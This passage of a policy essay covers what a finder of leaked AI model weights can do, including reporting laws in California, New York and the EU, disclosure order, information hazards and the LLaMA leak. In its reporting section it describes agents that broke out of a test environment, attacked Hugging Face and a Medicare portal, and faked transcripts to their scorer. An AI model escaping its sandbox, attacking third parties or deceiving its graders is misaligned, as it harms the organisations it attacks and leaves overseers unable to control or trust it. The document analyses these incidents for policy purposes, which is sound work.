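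The company could encrypt the weights and keep them offline in a vault, so that researchers could later find out how the model became dangerous. A retired model can stay offline because it has no customers. But the vault would have to keep states out for decades, and developers' present ratings give little reason to expect that. A promise to preserve models should exclude any model that the company can't protect at the level it recommends for models of that kind. Deleting such a model wouldn't always be a permanent loss, since a developer that keeps its data and methods could train a similar one again, at great expense.

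### What laboratories do when they find a dangerous pathogen

Biology has had binding rules for unexpected finds for much longer. AI companies have borrowed from biology before. Anthropic took the name and general idea of its AI safety levels from the biosafety levels used for handling microbes in laboratories.

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it controls most strictly. If a diagnostic laboratory that isn't registered to hold a select agent identifies one in a patient's sample, section 73.5 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives it seven days to transfer the agent to a registered laboratory or destroy it by a recognised method, unless the government instructs otherwise. Until then, the laboratory must secure the agent against theft, loss and release. It must also report the find to the federal authorities within the same seven days,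 or immediately by telephone, fax or email if the agent is one of the most dangerous, such as smallpox, anthrax or Ebola. It must keep a copy of the report for three years.

In the best-known find, on 1 July 2014, government scientists clearing out a laboratory storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, came across old vials labelled "variola", the smallpox virus. The vials apparently dated from the 1950s. The staff moved them into a secure laboratory and notified the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day. On 7 July, with police help, officials took them to the CDC's high-containment laboratory in Atlanta. Tests found smallpox DNA in six vials, and virus from two of them grew. The CDC planned to destroy the vials after testing and to invite the World Health Organization to watch.

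Someone who finds an AI model could follow much of this example. The staff in Bethesda secured the vials, told the authority and handed them over within a week, without testing whether the virus was alive. Seven days would also be a reasonable limit for a finder. By then the copy should be with the developer or a public body, or destroyed, unless an authority has asked in writing for more time.

The comparison is limited because a model is easier to copy unnoticed than a virus. Growing more of a virus takes a suitable laboratory, skill and time, and a stolen vial will be missing from its box. Copying a model takes only an afternoon and a spare drive, and the original stays where it was. When the CDC destroys a vial, it can be confident that nobody secretly made a perfect duplicate in the previous week, but someone who deletes a model has less reason to be.

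Even so, biologists haven't found a way to prove that nothing is left. By the mid-1980s, laboratories around the world had reported destroying their smallpox or sending it to one of two official stores, in the United States and the Soviet Union, but the Bethesda vials stayed in their storeroom for another thirty years.

The law on pathogens also starts from a list of known organisms. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, acknowledged that its higher safety levels had to cover systems that nobody had built yet, whereas the highest biosafety levels include specific pathogens that already exist. A laboratory that identifies smallpox knows at once which rules apply, but someone who finds a drive containing a terabyte of unlabelled model weights doesn't. No public body seems to have a standing duty to accept the drive.

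## Whom to tell, and in what order

A finder can report a dangerous model even if no public body will take the drive. The order of the calls matters because a stolen password works until somebody changes it, and nobody can withdraw a public warning.

### What each recipient can do

The developer usually knows the most about the model. It can compare the file's hash with those of its own versions, explain what the model does without the filters on its servers, cancel a leaked key and stop any agent it is running. It also has the most to lose if the news gets out.

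Governments can search premises, order companies to keep records and ask other governments for help. The public bodies that understand AI best may not have such powers. The UK's AISI, for example, has no regulation to enforce, as the lead drafters of the EU's safety rules for advanced models noted in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A finder may therefore need to tell both the police and an expert institute like AISI.

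Affected third parties are the people and companies whose data, passwords or software are at risk. They can replace credentials, fix flaws and save their logs, and usually nobody else can do this for them. They need very little information to start. Hugging Face's users, for example, could replace their access tokens without knowing whose agents had broken in.

Other laboratories can check whether the same thief or careless supplier has affected them too. But they compete with the developer, so it is normally better for the developer or a public body to contact them. Companies that host models are a partial exception, because they can take down uploaded copies.

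A public announcement reaches unidentified victims and pressures a company or agency that has ignored private warnings. But it also alerts people who might want a copy of the model that there is one to look for.

The Medicare case in Australia shows how long a warning can take to reach the people who need it. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August, told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, and acknowledged it in October. At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that part. The other 10 to 40 days passed after OpenAI knew. If a portal's operators keep their access logs for only a month or two, a warning after 12 weeks comes too late for them to check what happened.

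### Who has to report by law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires "frontier developers" to report any "critical safety incident" involving one of their frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

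The definition of a critical safety incident covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service steals a developer's best model, the developer therefore has no duty under this clause until somebody gets hurt, and by then it may be impossible to show which model was involved.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act nearly went further. The version the governor first signed, in December 2025, listed "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of model weights", as the National Law Review reported. Such an event counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. But the governor had already agreed changes with the legislature. According to *New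 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the earlier article and adopts California's definition, including its requirement of death or injury.

New York kept a shorter deadline. A developer must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If lives are in imminent danger, the deadline is 24 hours, as in California.

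The broadest rule on stolen weights is in a voluntary EU code. The binding law, Article 55 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. These are roughly the most capable models on the European market. Their providers must report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The Act's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage, mentions "accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases" and model theft, but as things a provider's cybersecurity should guard against.

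The Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the act, sets the definite deadlines. Signatories promise to report within five days if their model's involvement led to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", even if nobody is injured. The five days start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The Code defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories.

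| Rule | Who reports | When stolen or escaped weights count | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | developers of frontier models | if someone dies or is injured | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | developers of frontier models | if someone dies or is injured | 72 hours | office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | companies that signed it | without any injury | 5 days | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

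The Code's other reporting deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A signatory then updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

None of these rules requires the developer to tell the victim. A report on the Medicare access would have gone to an office in Sacramento or Brussels, which might not have told the Australian government. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list affected companies or other laboratories. Data breach laws may give victims a right to know, depending on what data the intruder reached.

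### Whether the law binds a finder

A finder has no duty to report under any of these rules. The two American laws cover incidents involving a developer's own frontier models, so they wouldn't apply even to a frontier developer that found a rival's model. Article 55 and the Code apply only to providers.

A clause in New York's law provides for action against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The clause concerns registration, not incidents, and it probably doesn't apply to a finder, because only large developers have to file that statement. Still, it gives a finder in New York one more reason not to run the model before seeing a lawyer.

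Both states let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The form requires the date, a short description, whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Someone who has found a drive full of weights, with no sign that anyone has been hurt, can't honestly give those reasons. The states must review developers' reports, but they only "may" review the public's. A finder can still send a report, but it might not be read.

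The European route is a little more open to outsiders. Signatories of the Code promise to tell users and "other third parties" about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the company or the authorities. SB 53 also helps indirectly by requiring a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a way for an ordinary person to contact it.

Finders often know things that the developer doesn't. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo that accompanied the governor's first signature of the RAISE Act. Under that memo, if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. The final law's reporting section has no such clause, although developers can amend a report later. A finder who keeps the download records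 and the hash can fill some of the gaps in the developer's knowledge.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

Mandatory reporting may not have covered even the attack on Hugging Face. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm that the attack did not cause, from bodily injury up to more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars of damage.

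The fourth kind involves a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena think the condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI had not designed its test to see whether agents would attack a real company. They were less sure about deception. The agents might simply have used every means they had, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about catastrophic risk seemed the hardest to meet, since the damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

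The faked transcripts that Wijk and colleagues found make deception somewhat easier to argue. OpenAI could reply that a scorer grades an agent's work but doesn't control or monitor the agent, and that most of the faking happened in small trials. Breaking out of the test environment defeated OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deceptive.

Arnold and Llerena seem to give too much weight to the small amount of damage when they consider catastrophic risk. The fourth clause requires evidence of increased risk, and an incident can provide that without doing much harm. The definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. A regulator would still have to show that something similar could plausibly kill or seriously injure more than 50 people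 or cost over a billion dollars. It could reasonably argue this because about 700 agents took part in the attack and their developer took days to notice, though OpenAI could contest this.

Arnold and Llerena's main conclusion still holds. A competent lawyer could have told OpenAI that it didn't have to report, at least under the American laws. New York's law wasn't yet in force, so it couldn't have applied anyway. They also point out that reporting is meant to get incidents investigated, but a company often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until it has investigated. New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps a little, but the company must still reasonably believe that every condition is met.

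The European Code is clearer. OpenAI signed it, and its five-day reporting deadline covers cyberattacks involving a signatory's model. OpenAI's staff had connected their agents to Hugging Face by 20 July, so the first report would have been due around 25 July. These reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if they have caused no harm. Where a full report would interfere with the response, they suggest a simple notice first and the details later. A duty to report stolen weights is unlikely to overwhelm the office that receives the reports, because few companies have frontier weights to lose and a confirmed theft should be rare. The usual objection to broad duties, that companies will report everything to avoid liability and send the office more reports than it can read,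 is a fair worry about vague categories such as deception.

### Voluntary channels

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) sets out the most detailed plan for passing on warnings, aimed mainly at the US government. A dual-use capability here means something a model can do that poses a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders, such as finding software flaws. The plan borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers who discover a flaw normally tell the software's maker privately and allow time to fix it before publishing.

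Finders would report to a coordinator, which would forward the important reports to defenders. A finder is anyone with evidence of a dangerous capability, including someone who works for the developer. The coordinator would be a government office, and defenders are the agencies and companies that can act on the risk. If a model could break into power stations, the coordinator would tell the agency responsible for energy, which could work with the operators on repairs before the news became public.

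The plan is about what models can do, but it would suit a leaked copy just as well. A hospital can fix the flaws that the model can exploit without knowing where the drive is, or even which company built the model. A single office could also notice that three finders in different cities have the same file, which no individual finder could see.

Only parts of this plan exist. It built on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's and New York's reporting offices could receive some of the same information, but they use the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also recommends that developers set up clear procedures for reports from independent researchers, and that someone develop a common vocabulary for sorting reports by urgency. It warns that several kinds of finders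 have reasons not to tell the government anything.

It names the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, as one candidate for the work on vocabulary. The Forum's members have agreed to share safety and security information with one another, which is probably the quickest way to warn several laboratories at once. An outside finder isn't a party to that agreement but can ask a member to pass the warning on. The member must then be willing to admit the leak to its rivals.

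A more informal proposal covers the first 72 hours after a laboratory sees one of its models do something alarming. In the first hours, the laboratory would save its logs, restrict access to the model and record what it observed separately from its interpretation. Independent evaluators would then check the evidence and rank the possible explanations, and accountable officials would decide what to do. By the third day, staff and users would be talking, so the public would need to hear who was investigating and when to expect more news. If another country seemed to be involved, officials would contact its government through an agreed technical channel before blaming anyone in public.

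This early draft, which nobody seems to have adopted, relies on arrangements that a finder doesn't have. But it identifies a real conflict of interest, since the laboratory has both the best evidence and the strongest reasons to settle quickly on a reassuring story. The draft's advice on writing reports is useful to finders too. "The file's hash matches none of the developer's published models" is an observation, while "this is a stolen frontier model" is a guess. If the first message mixes the two, later readers may treat the guess as established.

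### If the finder knows the developer

No law or professional code prescribes an order for finders to follow. We propose telling the people in danger first, then whoever can stop the problem at its source.

1. **At once: anyone in immediate danger.** If an agent is active on a company's network, or a stolen password is in use, the finder calls that company before identifying the model. The police or emergency services come first if lives are at risk.
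2. **The same day: the developer.** The finder uses a security contact from the developer's own website and sends the hash, the time and place of the find, and a list of known copies. They don't attach the model. They ask for a reply from a named person within 24 hours.
3. **Also the same day: a public body.** This should be the police or the national cybersecurity agency if there are signs of theft, with a copy to an AI institute if the country has one. In the EU, the AI Office is another suitable recipient.
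4. **Within about three days: other affected parties.** The developer will often know who they are and can warn them faster. The finder asks for confirmation that it has done so, and contacts them directly if it hasn't.
5. **Other laboratories**, through the developer or the public body.
6. **The public**, once the people who need to act have had a chance to do so.

The Hugging Face case is a good reason not to give the developer a few days before involving the government, as some finders will want to do out of courtesy. OpenAI's staff had an early alert about the test and let it continue, and any organisation can misjudge a warning like that. If the developer and the agency each independently have a one in five chance of overlooking the finder's message, the chance that both overlook it is one in 25.

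If you tell the developer and an agency at the same time, the agency may take over the case and slow the developer down. A short notice to the agency that the developer is already dealing with the problem should reduce that risk.

### If the developer is unknown or may be hiding something

A developer that asks the finder to keep quiet may be trying to avoid alerting a thief rather than concealing something. The finder has more reason for suspicion if the developer won't say whether it has checked the hash, denies a leak that the finder can document, or asks the finder to destroy the records along with the file. In these cases, and when nobody knows who made the model, the public body comes before the developer in the order of contact.

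1. **At once: anyone in immediate danger**, as before. There is no need to identify the developer first.
2. **The same day: a public body**, which receives the hash, the architecture and the finder's records. The finder asks for a case number and the name of the person responsible.
3. **The possible developers, through that body.** It can send the hash to several companies and ask each whether it matches one of their files. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, though the question does tell every company that something may have leaked. A suspected developer still has to hear about the problem, because it may be the only one able to fix it, but it should hear after the evidence is safe with somebody else.
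4. **After three days without a useful answer: a second public body**, such as a different regulator or another country's AI institute. The finder should take legal advice before sending anything abroad.
5. **Affected parties who are still unaware**, whether or not the agencies have finished their work.
6. **The public**, if private warnings have failed and people remain at risk.

An employee who finds that their company is hiding a leak may have legal protections that an outsider lacks. SB 53 protects frontier developers' staff whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also let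 these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer at a supplier who comes across the same leaked file isn't covered by SB 53 and would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

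## What to keep secret, from whom and for how long

A warning about a dangerous model can be a single sentence or can include the model itself. The astronomers' declaration calls for the finders of a signal to publish everything, while Turchin would have them publish almost nothing. A finder can also tell different people different parts of what they know, but must first work out which parts are dangerous.

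### Four kinds of hazard

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the dangers of true information. Four of them apply to a found model.

Data hazards are details that somebody could use directly, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or a model's weights. An idea can be hazardous even without details, because someone who hears that a little extra training removes a model's refusals can work out much of the rest. Drawing attention to information can be hazardous even when it is already public. In a 1999 memo that a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, the future al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Proof that something is possible can also be hazardous, because rivals learn from it that trying the same thing won't be a waste of time. Bostrom and Turchin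 both give the atomic bomb as an example.

### Five layers of a find

What a finder knows about a model falls roughly into five layers.

| What the finder knows | Who needs to know it | Who could do harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the model is outside its developer's control | the developer, the police, possible victims | people who would start looking for a copy, and a thief who learns that someone has noticed |
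| Where the copy is | the developer, the police, the company whose server it is on | anyone who wants to take a copy |
| What the model can do | the makers and operators of systems at risk | attackers choosing a target, and rivals deciding what to build |
| How testers drew out those abilities | the developer, and an institute checking the claim | anyone with access to a similar model |
| The weights | investigators, or an institute that will test the model | anyone who can rent a suitable server |

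If the model is on an open server, its address is as dangerous as the weights, because anyone who has the address can download them. Hardly anyone outside an investigation needs the address.

Instructions for drawing out a model's abilities deserve nearly as much care as its weights. They may be only a few lines long and may work on a related model that the public can already use. A person with a working jailbreak may need only an ordinary account, while running a large model's stolen weights requires paying for a server.

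The risk of disclosing a model's abilities depends on how much detail the finder gives. Attackers in 2026 already know that AI models can find flaws in software, but if they learn that a model can get past a particular product's login page, they know where to look. The finder should share that kind of detail only with people who can fix the product or protect the machines that run it.

The existence of the leak is usually the safest fact to reveal. If copies are already on file-sharing sites, the people most likely to misuse the model probably know about it, and only the potential victims don't. But if the finder has the only stray copy, the public gains little from hearing about the leak while the police are still looking for the thief.

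### One model, two notices

Suppose a hosting company finds a large AI model on a server that a customer has stopped paying for. The developer recognises the hash and confirms it never released the model. In the developer's tests, the model broke into the Harrow gateway, a fictional device that lets office staff log in from home. The hosting company's logs show somebody downloaded the model before the company found it.

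The company leaves the model switched off and calls Harrow. The developer sends Harrow the technical details of the flaw, and Harrow needs two weeks to write an update. Meanwhile, the hosting company sends a notice to the national cybersecurity agency, which passes it on to organisations that use the gateway:

> On 3 March we found an unreleased AI model on a server in our data centre. Its developer has confirmed the file is genuine. We have disconnected the server, but somebody downloaded a copy on 26 February and we don't know who. In the developer's tests, the model broke into Harrow gateways, versions 7 to 9, without a password. We have not repeated the tests. An attacker using this model could try many gateways at once. Harrow plans to release an update on 17 March. Until then, we recommend turning off remote administration and checking your logs for new administrator accounts nobody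 recognises. Please share this only with people who maintain these gateways. We will write again on 10 March, or sooner if anyone reports an attack.

On 17 March, the company publishes a second notice:

> Somebody placed an unreleased AI model on a server in our data centre. We have secured that copy. At least one other copy may exist, and the police are investigating. The model can exploit a flaw in Harrow gateways. If your organisation uses one, it should install today's update. You don't need to do anything at home. We will publish a fuller account by 15 June.

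The defenders' notice names the product because operators can't protect a gateway without knowing which one is at risk. It also separates what the company saw from what the developer told it, so readers can judge how reliable each claim is. It leaves out the server's address, the developer's prompts and how the flaw works, since none of these would help an operator who can't write the update.

Harrow delays the public notice until the update is released because the agency has already reached most operators, so an earlier notice would tell more attackers than operators about the flaw. Waiting longer would be pointless because attackers can compare the old software with the new and see what Harrow changed. If attacks began before 17 March, the company should publish the notice at once and include the advice about remote administration.

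The two notices differ in detail but don't contradict each other. A notice sent to hundreds of organisations will probably leak, and a company that has told the public there is nothing to worry about would then struggle to get anyone to believe its next warning.

### Earlier attempts at secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its research results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It feared that a better understanding of AI would also help people build more powerful systems. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun under this policy had largely failed, so the secrecy had mostly protected work that MIRI no longer had much hope for. Nobody could have known that in 2018, but the secrecy also gave outsiders little chance to point out problems along the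 way. By 2024 MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public communication.

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it announced the model, which had 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

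That result could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. Either way, OpenAI couldn't have kept the model to itself for much longer. Two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own version in August 2019, using about $50,000 worth of computing. By 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could reproduce GPT-2 in a day for $672. OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, secret and sold access to it through its own servers. It released open-weight language models again in 2025.

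A student called Connor Leahy had also tried to copy GPT-2 in 2019. He planned to publish his version but changed his mind after other people argued that it would set a bad example. He later co-founded the AI company Conjecture, which published an internal information-hazard policy in 2022. Conjecture classed its projects as secret (known only to named people), private (shared with limited groups) or public. This was better than relying on general discretion, because staff could tell who was allowed to know what. There seems to be no public account of how well the policy worked.

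### The encryption discoveries

In late 2026 AI companies had to decide how to disclose discoveries about encryption that might help attackers. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the problems underlying those standards. The attack needs a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists, and for the key sizes in use it is slower than known methods, so Anthropic could release the full proofs at little risk. It had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing.

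Two days later, the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some of the encryption that people rely on today, according to Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The agency told the operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

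The agencies didn't name the companies or describe the discoveries. An unnamed US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The companies disclosed even less. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which OpenAI and six other companies also signed, is two sentences long. It supports the government's guidance and the move to new encryption, but doesn't mention AI or any discovery.

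The authorities had therefore revealed that the discoveries existed and what defenders should do, but withheld which systems were weak and how to attack them. Outsiders worked out the probable weak point within hours. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, in its guidance, told operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites, but accepted 3,072-bit RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most web connections and many messaging apps, were probably broken or much weaker than thought.

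HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relays his reasoning and an NBC News report that OpenAI and Anthropic had found flaws affecting two such curves, P-256 and Curve25519. The guidance alone was weak evidence, since the NSA had already left 256-bit curves off its 2015 list of approved methods. But Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, which made the guess seem much more plausible.

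Any instruction to stop using something hints at where the weakness is, but knowing that a weakness exists is different from knowing how to exploit it, so the partial secrecy didn't necessarily fail. The method could still be worth hiding from ordinary criminals. A rival laboratory with a strong model of its own needs the method less, because it now knows which problem to give the model.

### How silence became a signal

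Rumours had started well before the NSA's warning. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (thezvi) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted on 25 November that AI laboratories almost certainly had undisclosed cryptographic "bombshells". Four days later, an Anthropic engineer shared the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members assess reported weaknesses in encryption and advise on how to disclose them. People thought this meant Anthropic was about to announce a disaster, and he had to explain that the group was independent. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break.

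Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, finds it ironic that people took the creation of a group meant to communicate calmly as evidence of catastrophe. She argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That is fair, but the group's website went up a day before its first statement was ready, which gave people time to guess why the group had been formed. Before doing something visible, such as calling in outside experts, a finder should have a short statement ready that explains why.

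A finder shouldn't rely on hashing to conceal who made a model, because anyone can hash likely company names until one matches. The cryptocurrency founder Charles Hoskinson said he had received a briefing on Anthropic's paper, and posted a hash of its title. By the next morning, somebody had recovered the title, presumably by guessing in this way. A hash hides a terabyte of unpublished weights well because nobody can guess the file, but it is a poor way to hide a title, a company's name or a short password.

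### The case against secrecy

Secrecy can hide negligence. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and appeared to be a private individual. They may have been right, but they had a conflict of interest, because they were deciding whether to disclose their own company's security failure.

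Secrecy also delays defence, even when officials issue a warning. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed in December 2026 that he had received a briefing but said he couldn't yet give all the details. He told people to assume that anything using either RSA or elliptic curves was affected. NBC's source said that RSA was not. An organisation that took Prince's advice might have spent its first weeks replacing systems that could have waited. (Both methods will have to go eventually, because a large enough quantum computer would break them.)

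Another objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't check a claim of danger if the evidence is withheld. A company may exaggerate the danger to impress investors or to win rules that burden its competitors, or it may be honestly mistaken. Checking is hard even with the evidence. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of a standard encryption method, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the attack worked. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer in the review group, wants AI companies to publish their failed attacks too, arguing that people may otherwise abandon sound encryption methods.

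Finally, secrecy favours whoever already has the secret. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had long known about a weakness in 256-bit curves and spoke up only when AI models could find it too. His evidence is circumstantial. It is mainly that the agency dropped those curves in 2015, which it might have done out of caution anyway. But if he is right, the agency could read people's messages for a decade because they didn't know they needed better encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that new code-breaking methods found by AI companies may also be vulnerable to theft, which would give them to thieves while the public still lacked them.

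These objections are strongest against hiding a leak from the people it endangers, and much weaker against hiding the weights or the server's address, which the public can't use to protect itself. Delaying the publication of harmless findings can also do harm. The mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that weeks of secrecy about Anthropic's lattice paper had caused needless panic. thezvi replies that critics who assumed nothing serious was going on were wrong, since there were other discoveries. Both can be right, because the more serious discoveries justified caution without making the lattice paper dangerous.

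### Conditions for keeping a secret

A finder who withholds something should write down a reason specific enough for someone to notice when it stops being true, such as "Harrow's customers can't yet fix the flaw" rather than "This model is dangerous." The reason should cover only the information that needs hiding, so that a good argument for withholding a prompt isn't also used to hide the leak.

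A named reviewer with no stake in the matter should see the full evidence and be free to say publicly whether the secrecy is justified. The Cryptography Incident Review Group did something close to this for the lattice papers. Its members stated under their own names that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards. For the discoveries behind the NSA's warning, the public had to rely mainly on the word of officials and of companies that already knew the details. A government AI institute could review a found model, as long as the same government wasn't hoping to use it.

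The secret also needs an end date. Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven if attackers are already exploiting it. A finder could apply the same limits to keeping secret the details of what a model can do to a particular product. Other people may discover the flaw during that time. If the chance of this is 1% a day (an invented figure), the chance that someone else has found the flaw is 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90, so each extension protects less than the last.

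It is better to set a calendar date for disclosing each layer than to promise to publish "once everyone is safe", which could take years. Matishak and Martin report that US agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, and the NSA warned that some devices may be difficult to update at all. Any extension should require the reviewer's written agreement. The existence of the leak might stay secret for days and the affected product for weeks. After the copy is gone, the finder can reveal where it was. The weights should stay secret indefinitely, unless their developer has already published them.

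### Protection for people who break the silence

Even a well-designed secret can end up protecting the wrong people, so someone who knows it must be able to report it safely. California's SB 53 protects only some employees of frontier developers. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects anyone, but only from liability under trade-secret law. The disclosure must be made in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. This should cover a finder who reports a suspected theft of weights, whether or not they work for the developer. It doesn't cover telling a journalist or excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence.

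The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who report security failures that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, even if nobody had broken a law. It doesn't seem to have passed.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, so an engineer at a supplier who discovers a hidden leak is better protected in Europe than under SB 53. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, which normally has three months to respond, or six in complicated cases. They can go public if the authority takes no useful action in that time, or immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

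The directive protects only people who learned of the breach through their work, so it doesn't cover somebody who comes across a model at home. It also doesn't override national rules on classified information. If a government classifies the find, an official who thinks the secrecy is unjustified may be able to complain only through the government's own channels.

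## After the weights or the access have spread

The developer, the websites that host the files and the people who have downloaded a copy can still influence how many others get the model and how easily they can run it, even when nobody can recall every copy.

### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The licence ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a torrent of the model on the web forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent get pieces of the file from one another, so there is no central server to switch off.

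Meta didn't deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Within days it was also asking websites to remove copies. In a notice to the code-hosting site GitHub on 20 March, Meta (2023) demanded the removal of llama-dl, a project for downloading the weights, and other users' copies of it. Such notices work on companies with an address and a legal department, but they couldn't stop people from sharing the weights by torrent.

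Hugging Face also received a request. In *Legal issue(s)*, staff member osanseviero asked Meta and the uploader to respond, publicly if possible, while the company investigated. That is a fair way to handle a copyright dispute over a modest chatbot. If the model could do serious harm, the host should block downloads before holding the discussion.

The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment* pointed out that when LLaMA leaked, the largest version needed hardware few hobbyists could afford. The smaller versions soon became much easier to run. That March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. It stored each weight in about four bits instead of 16, which cut the file from roughly 14 gigabytes to 4. Stanford researchers turned the same model into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600 and published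 their data and code, so anyone with the leaked weights could do the same.

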